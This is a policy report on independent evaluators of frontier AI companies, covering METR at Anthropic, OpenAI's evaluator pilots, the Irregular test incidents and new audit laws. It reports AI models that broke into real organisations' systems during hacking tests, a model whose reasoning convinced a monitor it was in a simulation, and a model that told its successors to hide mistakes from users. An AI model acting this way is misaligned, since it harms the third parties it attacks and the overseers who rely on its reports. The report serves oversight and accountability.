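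METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

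The result depends heavily on the choice of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method, so it understates the overall uncertainty. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that there was also disagreement within METR's team.

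METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had mattered in late 2025. Some of the evidence came from staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model. They said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found such reports hard to interpret, with good reason. If people's work were the only limit on progress and they did 12 times as much, the models would be improving far more than twice as fast. Either the staff overestimate the benefit or something other than their work is limiting progress.

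Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but without that analysis readers cannot judge how hard it looked.

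McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk that METR was studying. The safety argument is plausible, but it leads to the same redactions as the commercial one, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator read the full version and state whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This would protect the secrets and give readers two judgements, but it requires a second team with the necessary skill.

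The clearest benefit of access came from a companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was only just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with the data, but a reader would probably have imagined a much lower number.

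METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This was an audit in the strict sense, which an evaluator with access only to the finished model could not have done.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had not yet announced any arrangement when it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records for that investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for both organisations.

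OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described in an open letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising the contracts.

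The researchers gave a different account. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the three warned that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators.

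OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals are likely to affect embedded evaluation. An outside evaluator learns how a company works mainly from employees who take the time to explain it, and an employee who has seen a colleague lose his job after working closely with evaluators will probably explain less. Companies do need to protect their secrets, and well-meaning staff sometimes share too much. A written rule on what staff may share with an evaluator, agreed before the work starts, would protect both the employee and the company.

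### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on the assessment, they would have access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe what each organisation will do.

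Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will send six people for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward a model for working against its developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* mentions OpenAI's earlier finding that one of its models, during training, left instructions for its successors to hide mistakes from users.

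Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks on the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation in its models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside a model as it works, will help monitor and debug training.

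The terms that NDTV, thezvi and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe differ from Anthropic's on nearly every point.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and documents |
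| Limits | No customer data, privileged information or architecture | OpenAI can restrict access for security, technical or commercial reasons | OpenAI decides on each further request |
| Publication | No veto over findings | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions |

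The two programmes differ most in how much contact evaluators can have with employees. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If someone else approaches them, they have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR, the American public radio network, that assessors can ask to speak to others (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). That may be enough for an evaluator who knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an employee who has noticed a problem and wants to report it quietly.

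Apollo also cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for two days, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs and publish the finding if it found one. Without access to those logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said.

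Some rule like this is reasonable, because a casual remark may be wrong and an evaluator should look for better evidence before publishing it. But auditors of safety culture depend on information that exists only in employees' memories, such as who objected to a decision and how managers responded, and the rule gives the company a say over that information too.

Transluce has been unusually open about its own position. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce will publish a record of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so at least one group of readers can compare the public version with the original. However,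 the committee's members sit on the board of a foundation connected with OpenAI, and they would need some skill in evaluation to notice that a redaction has changed the meaning of a result.

### The pilots and Altman's pledge

In the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. No assessor had access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for internal messages. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

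OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. thezvi thinks the pilots may well satisfy that promise.

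The pilots do not meet Altman's standard. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it negotiated. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and never read the company's messages would find the job very difficult. The pilots also do not check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which Anthropic's description of embedded evaluation included.

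It is harder to say whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is working towards it slowly. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect model release decisions, but they have not settled the details. Nathan Calvin, another critic of the narrow scope, still thought the pilots were reasonable collaborations if they were a first step. If OpenAI gives evaluators Slack access and unrestricted interviews next year, the criticism will look premature, but another round of six-week projects on topics the company has chosen would largely confirm it.

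### Who learns from the work

Goodfire's project is the easiest to classify because OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience", and they will use the findings to make their models safer. Goodfire is therefore helping operators, much as a consultant would. This may well prevent more harm than a published audit would, because the people who receive the findings can change the model the same week. It gives the public much less assurance, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. A recent takeover target can be a poor choice to audit the company, even if it teaches the company's engineers well.

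Operators also learn from METR's attacks on monitoring systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking these systems at Anthropic. At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did a similar three-week exercise, which METR published in October. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. The second also spread skill between two evaluating organisations, as Brundage and colleagues hoped mixed audit teams would. It is probably the nearest thing to an apprenticeship in either company's programme.

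Apollo and Transluce will mostly be learning rather than training others. In a few months their staff will see how a frontier company designs its safety tests and where those tests fall short. They can use some of what they learn at the next company, and Transluce's record of what it requested and what it was refused will help other evaluators negotiate. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of later projects. Neither company's programme seems to reserve places for trainees or time for teaching. Anthropic and Accenture's investment is explicitly meant to build capacity, but the results will depend heavily on who does the training. If Anthropic's own staff train Accenture's evaluators, they may learn to look for the problems that Anthropic already knows about.

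Rules that protect secrets can prevent even informal teaching. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR keeps an information barrier around its embedded team, so METR staff who work on other Anthropic projects cannot see what the team is doing. The barrier makes leaks less likely, which is presumably one reason Anthropic could agree to such deep access. But the six evaluators may learn more about a frontier company than almost any other outsider and be unable to discuss it with colleagues outside the team. In the growth formula, f is then close to zero for everything that only the embedded team has seen.

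A cooling-off period is a period after an assessment when an evaluator may not take certain jobs, such as one at the company or at a competitor. It protects independence, because an evaluator who hopes for a job offer next month has a reason to be lenient. It also gives secrets time to go out of date. Transluce's published terms do not mention a cooling-off period, although OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest beforehand.

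Cooling-off rules are a problem when experts are scarce. As an invented example, an evaluator might work inside one company for four months and then have to wait six months before entering a competitor. If every assignment is at a different company, each evaluator is available for only four months in every ten, so a pool of 30 can keep 12 at work inside companies at any time. The other 18 could teach while they wait. They would have to leave out confidential details, but much of the skill is general. An experienced evaluator can use published models and invented cases to show trainees how to search a large set of transcripts for rare misbehaviour, or how to interview an engineer who is nervous about talking.

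Judgement about real evidence is harder to pass on. When METR decided how much weight to give to staff who said they were 12 times as productive, it could compare their claims with internal data that others will never see. A trainee who reads only the published report learns the conclusion and can reconstruct some of the reasoning. To practise the judgement, the trainee needs to take part in the evaluation, with the same clearance as the rest of the team. Companies could allow this at little extra risk by approving one or two junior evaluators for each team.

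The companies would still choose who gains the experience. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's embedded staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns. But experience inside a frontier company will probably become the main qualification for senior jobs in evaluation. If two or three companies decide who gets it, they will strongly influence who leads the profession, even if they never reject anyone for being critical. A neutral body could reduce this influence by keeping a list of cleared evaluators that companies had to choose from.

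### Whether six people can audit such a company

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, does not think six people can audit a frontier AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and that a small team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with them. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank examination, but Krell pointed out that large banks have bigger teams of examiners, with decades of practice behind them. He still welcomed the access and called the arrangement a pilot.

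METR's November study took about half a person-year to answer one large question, with wide uncertainty. As a rough guide, six full-time people working at that rate could answer about 11 such questions a year. That is enough to cover a company's most important safety claims, but not to check its security, its training data, every internal deployment and how managers treat staff who object. New models also arrive every few months, so some answers would be out of date within the year.

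The volume of documents is a less serious problem than Krell suggests, at least for common faults. If 1% of a company's records contain a certain fault, an evaluator who reads 300 records at random has a 95% chance of seeing it, whether the company has 10,000 records or 10 million. If the fault appears in one record in 10,000, the chance falls to about 3%, and the evaluator would have to read about 30,000 records to raise it to 95%. AI tools can do much of that reading, but an evaluator who uses Anthropic's models to search Anthropic's records has to check that the models don't miss the same faults as the company's own monitoring. Random sampling also works only if the records are complete, and a model that is hiding its behaviour may leave no evidence of it there.

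Krell compared a small team's results to sampling error "dressed up as assurance". That is a fair warning about clean reports, since six people who find nothing wrong may have missed many problems in the areas they did not reach. It applies much less to the faults they do find. One person discovered several vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's monitoring in only three weeks, and those are real regardless of the team's size. METR's correction to the public account of Anthropic's research speed is equally useful, although it does not cover the company's other claims.

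A team of six can therefore audit particular claims, and should say which ones. METR has promised that its reports will describe their scope, access and other limits. A list of the important questions the team did not have time to examine would be even more useful. It would keep readers from assuming that the team had approved whatever the report left out, and it would show the next evaluators where to start.

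Krell's test is whether Anthropic increases the number of embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. Money may not be the main obstacle, given the sums Anthropic and Accenture have announced. METR has to find people who can do the work, and it is already supplying staff to both companies. If each of the six evaluators at Anthropic took on one trainee, the team could double in a year or so, but it would answer fewer questions in the meantime. Anthropic would also have to let the trainees in.

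## One testing contractor and failures at several AI companies

METR supplies evaluators to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could mislead both companies. A mistake at another small tester, Irregular, had already affected four companies. Irregular, an Israeli company that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023, builds simulated computer networks in which AI models attempt hacking exercises, so that developers can judge how dangerous a model is before they release it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had strayed from such exercises and broken into real organisations' systems.

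### Whether the companies named Irregular

Anthropic named Irregular as its evaluation partner in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). When it disclosed a fourth incident in September, Anthropic wrote only that the same partner had built all four tests. Irregular must therefore also have built the fourth, and SecurityWeek reported it that way. OpenAI (2026) also named the company, as did Meta, whose spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that Simon Willison quotes from CNN.

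Google is the exception. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a Google executive who mentioned only "our training partner". Irregular confirmed the connection.

| Company | Incidents disclosed | When they happened | When the company disclosed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | One in January, the others from April | 30 July (three) and September (one) |
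| OpenAI | 1 | Not stated | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google | 3 | May | 18 September |

The Next Web (2026) reasonably called the affair a single point of failure, but it counted the attack on Hugging Face as part of it, and OpenAI says that attack was separate. In that attack, the models had to break out of a sealed environment, while Irregular had left its environment open.

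### What went wrong

The tests should have been offline, and the models' prompts described them that way, but they had a live internet connection. In one scenario, the fictional target also had the same name as a real web address, and models from several companies mistook the real site for part of the exercise. The worst of Anthropic's incidents exposed several hundred rows of a real organisation's data.

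Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Sabin reports that a source similarly told Axios the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which leaves little time to check the setup.

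The models were also at fault. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that its models had explained away good evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

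Google's model stopped once it identified the companies as real. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That argument is weak because one safeguard worked only after another had failed and the model had entered three companies' systems.

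### Six months without detection

The earliest known incident was in January. Nobody noticed the problem until Anthropic began reviewing its old tests on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had found three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. The January incident was not found until August, because Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts (records of what the model did). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Lahav told Bloomberg that the fix took less than a day.

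Such incidents are hard to find by hand. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is too rare for a small random sample to catch reliably.

UK AISI had a similar problem in its own tests and caught it much faster. It began an evaluation on 25 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet but had not told them how they could use it. Anthropic had also set no limits in its prompts on where its models could search. Organisations with different setups had left a similar gap in their instructions, so changing contractors alone would not have prevented this kind of mistake.

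Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, did little to restore confidence. It attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular also said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google did not confirm its incidents until later. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward complained that an outside reader could not check any of the account. Irregular gave no total number of incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company had earlier refused to say whether other clients were affected.

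### What changed

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. Testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must now:

- cut off internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
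- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and confirm that the exercise has a solution;
- state the limits of the exercise as instructions to the model;
- monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes beyond those limits.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will first work with the tester to check whether they can reliably stop a model that oversteps.

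Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It is expanding human review of what models do during tests and has created an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each setup with its customers and to recheck fictional names before each run. OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers.

Extra layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The new live monitors caught them reliably, but one that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning had concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that as true.

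### The arithmetic of shared errors

A common failure is one mistake that affects several organisations because they rely on the same people, methods or supplier. It can also undermine a second opinion. Suppose that two evaluators each miss 20% of the flaws in AI systems. The chance that both miss the same flaw is:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each evaluator's chance of missing a flaw (0.2), and r is the correlation between their errors. When r is 0, the errors are independent and the chance that both evaluators miss a flaw is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. When r is 1, they miss exactly the same flaws.

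| Correlation of errors | Flaws both miss, out of 100 | Flaws the second evaluator adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second evaluator is only half as useful as one whose errors are independent. A worse evaluator who missed 60% of flaws, but independently of the first, would add just as much (0.2 × 0.6 = 12% missed by both). A company that employs one excellent evaluator may therefore gain more from a mediocre one with different training than from one who closely resembles the first.

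Hiring more evaluators of the same kind doesn't solve this. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because all evaluators learned the same method. For half of the flaws, this method determines whether they all find a flaw or all miss it, and they judge the other half independently. Then 10.4% of flaws would get past all three evaluators, and 10% would get past even 100. With three independent evaluators, only 0.8% would.

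This is a serious problem for a teaching cohort because if the first 20 experts in the earlier example share a blind spot, most of the people they train will probably learn it. The growth formula counts people, so it overstates how many independent judgements they can provide.

### Concentration beyond one contractor

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide can do this work, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Fewer still can run the most advanced security tests. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who leads AI work at the startup Von, named METR and Apollo Research as having expertise similar to Irregular's, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor în care modele AI*, which draws on CNBC's reporting.

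Irregular is also small. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* cites an estimate of about 35 employees, while Nevo gives 50 in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*. He says the company has lost no clients over the incidents. Clients may have stayed because they trust Irregular, or because they had few alternatives.

Short deadlines can make evaluators fail in the same way even when they have nothing else in common, because rushed teams are likely to skip the same slow checks. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, although the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

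Evaluators also tend to know one another and the people they assess. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably met. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. It recently adopted a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

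METR's funding is more independent than Irregular's, since AI companies pay Irregular as clients. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it gets free use of their models. It acknowledges that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship" with the companies. METR could fairly easily replace the free use with money from elsewhere, but not the access to unreleased models.

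Philanthropic funders can also narrow the field, since the programmes they pay for steer many careers, as Coefficient Giving's survey suggested. If one funder pays for most of the courses and fellowships, new evaluators will have read the same papers and learned from the same teachers, even if the funder never interferes with anyone's findings.

Irregular also works with unreleased models from several competing companies, sometimes with their safeguards reduced. An intruder who broke into such a firm might gain access to all of them at once. Internal information barriers limit what each employee can see, but they help less against someone who gains control of the whole network.

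### The effective altruism criticism

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to find the ways to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a major risk. Some White House officials and AI executives also think evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

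METR replied that it takes no funding from the companies, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former company staff are well suited to testing models. The timing is relevant only to Christiano's case. What the companies and officials said is true, but it explains why the ties exist without showing that they are harmless.

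The two criticisms imply opposite errors, since friends of the companies would be too lenient and people who had long expected catastrophe would be too alarmed. METR's November studies fit neither description well. METR found that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was speeding up, but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Similarly, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and called this "really good news".

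A shared outlook probably has more influence on which questions evaluators ask. Eric Syphard of Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for its own clients, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often models introduce security flaws into software. Evaluators who worry mainly about catastrophe could easily overlook such an ordinary fault, even if every test they run is fair.

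### The case for a small field

Limiting the most sensitive testing to a few specialists has advantages. Realistic test environments are difficult to build, and a small team of specialists can review one another's work more closely than a large industry of beginners could. Limiting access also reduces the chance of a leak. However, the Irregular case is poor evidence that concentrating the work keeps standards high. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that he would have expected a testing firm to solve its monitoring problems before offering the service.

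The case does show that a shared contractor can spread a warning. Anthropic found the problem on its own, but Irregular also worked for its competitors, and Sabin reports that Irregular had notified the relevant companies by late July. If the companies had used four separate contractors, each might have kept its own incident private. An evaluator that has seen several companies' systems can also recognise a weakness at one company that it has already found at another.

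Concentration may even make incidents rarer. Suppose each contractor has an independent 10% chance of a serious error each year. If four companies share one contractor, there is a 10% chance that all four are affected. If each has its own, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one is affected, but only a 0.01% chance that all four are. The expected number of affected companies is 0.4 in both cases. Sharing is therefore reasonable when the damage is small and a lesson learned at one company helps the others, but much riskier when a simultaneous failure could leave nobody able to check the most dangerous models.

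### Safeguards for each risk

Each of these risks needs a different remedy.

| Risk | Safeguard | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor misconfigures a test | The AI company checks the isolation itself before each run | Both may use the same faulty checklist |
| A fault lasts for months | Live monitoring, and a duty to warn all clients | A monitor may believe the model's own reasoning |
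| Evaluators miss the same flaws | A second team with different training and methods | Flaws that are hard for everyone |
| An evaluator depends on a company's money or models | Pooled funding and a legal right of access | Personal ties |
| An evaluator has friends or family at the company | Disclosure, and a different person on that project | A shared outlook across the field |
| An intruder steals several companies' secrets | Separate systems for each client, with access that expires | Knowledge in employees' heads |
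| A small evaluator loses its experienced staff, as bank supervisors sometimes do | Trained deputies and written methods | Judgement that nobody has written down |

Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt and probably the one companies and evaluators use most, but it does not fix a misconfigured network. Replacing METR's staff with people who have no ties to AI researchers would not have closed Irregular's internet connection either. Anthropic's technical rules are the most useful measures for the contractor incidents, provided that someone else checks that the contractor follows them.

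Shared blind spots are harder to deal with because nobody knows how large they are. Evaluators could estimate their size by planting known flaws in a test system and recording which flaws each team misses. If two teams each miss 20 of 100 planted flaws and 12 of those are the same, the correlation between their misses is about 0.5. Some of that overlap would come from flaws that anyone would find difficult to spot. If a third team from another field, such as aviation safety or financial auditing, finds most of the 12, the first two teams need different training more than extra time.

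## Audit laws and the supply of qualified auditors

The field does not yet have the people for one team of evaluators to check another's work, and new laws will soon increase demand for them. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. California passed two laws about auditors in September, and stricter bills are before Congress and the Massachusetts legislature. Several of these measures rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government authorises or recognises to assess AI companies or their systems.

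### What the laws and bills require

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor then reports any failures and makes recommendations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that most of the law takes effect in January 2027 but the audits start only in January 2028. The delay gives both developers and auditors time to prepare.

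Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. Earlier laws in California and New York mostly required companies to disclose how they handle risk, without an outside check. Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026) calls the Illinois check fairly light because auditors measure companies against their own promises. A developer that promises ten safety tests and runs nine could do worse in an audit than one that promises five and runs them all.

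The two California laws deal with the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, an organisation can ask the state's Government Operations Agency to designate it as an IVO if it can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Would-be IVOs need the designation by 2028, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom has also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the most advanced AI companies should have to admit embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Their advice was due in November.

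Illinois requires audits, but it demands only that auditors be competent and financially independent of the developers, and it doesn't assign anyone to decide who qualifies. California will designate qualified auditors, though it doesn't require audits. A developer covered by the Illinois law could choose an auditor designated by California, which would give outsiders at least some reason to think the auditor is competent.

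The Massachusetts proposal is much more demanding. A section of the Mass Wins Act would require annual compliance audits and, about every four months, an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks from a company's models. IVOs would see models in advance and could question the companies. Ben Snyder of Encode, an advocacy group, told Irwin that the proposal is stronger than any AI safety regulation now in force. On 13 November the bill was still in conference, where legislators from the two chambers negotiate a final text, so the terms may change.

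In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the bill, IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess very large developers every six months. For the largest developers, IVOs would judge both whether the company follows its own practices and whether those practices are good enough. Irwin thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress. If it doesn't, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on another bill, under which the government would do some of the assessments until enough private auditors are ready.

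| Measure | Whom it covers | How often | From when | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yearly compliance audit | January 2028 | Law |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want IVO status | No compulsory audits | Designation by 2028 | Law |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | No compulsory audits | Registration by 2029 | Law |
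| Massachusetts proposal | AI companies | Yearly compliance audit, and a risk evaluation about every four months | Not settled | In conference |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developers | Every six months | Not settled | Introduced, unlikely to pass this Congress |
| Jacobs–Beyer plan | Not published | Not published | Not published | In preparation |

Other states are trying smaller schemes. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five IVOs, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Ohio is considering a voluntary licence, and Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. Audit requirements can also be dropped late in the process. New York's RAISE Act originally contained one, but it was removed before the governor signed the law.

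### How many auditors the laws would need

The Institute for Security and Technology put the number of leading AI companies at about five, so even strict laws would require dozens of auditors rather than thousands. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about half a person-year to answer one large question. Suppose a yearly compliance audit covers eight questions of that size, and so takes four person-years, while one of the four-monthly risk evaluations in Massachusetts takes two. An assessment under the FRONTIER Act might also take four, though judging whether a company's practices are good enough would probably take longer. These are rough guesses, but they allow a comparison.

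| Measure | Assessments a year, for five companies | Person-years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 5 | 20 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10 | 40 |
| Massachusetts proposal | 20 | 50 |

In the earlier example of a teaching cohort, 20 experts who did no teaching could just meet the demand from Illinois but would never meet the demand from Massachusetts. If they spent half their time teaching, they and their trainees could supply 24 person-years in the second year and 58 in the third. A teaching cohort that started in January 2027 could handle the first Illinois audits in 2028 and a law like the Massachusetts proposal in 2029. The long delay in the Illinois law therefore looks sensible if someone uses the time to train auditors.

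The totals could be lower if one audit satisfied several laws, or higher because the Massachusetts evaluations apply to models and a company may have several. METR's study took eleven weeks, so a team working at that pace on the four-month cycle would have only about six weeks between evaluations to finish its report, prepare for the next one and teach.

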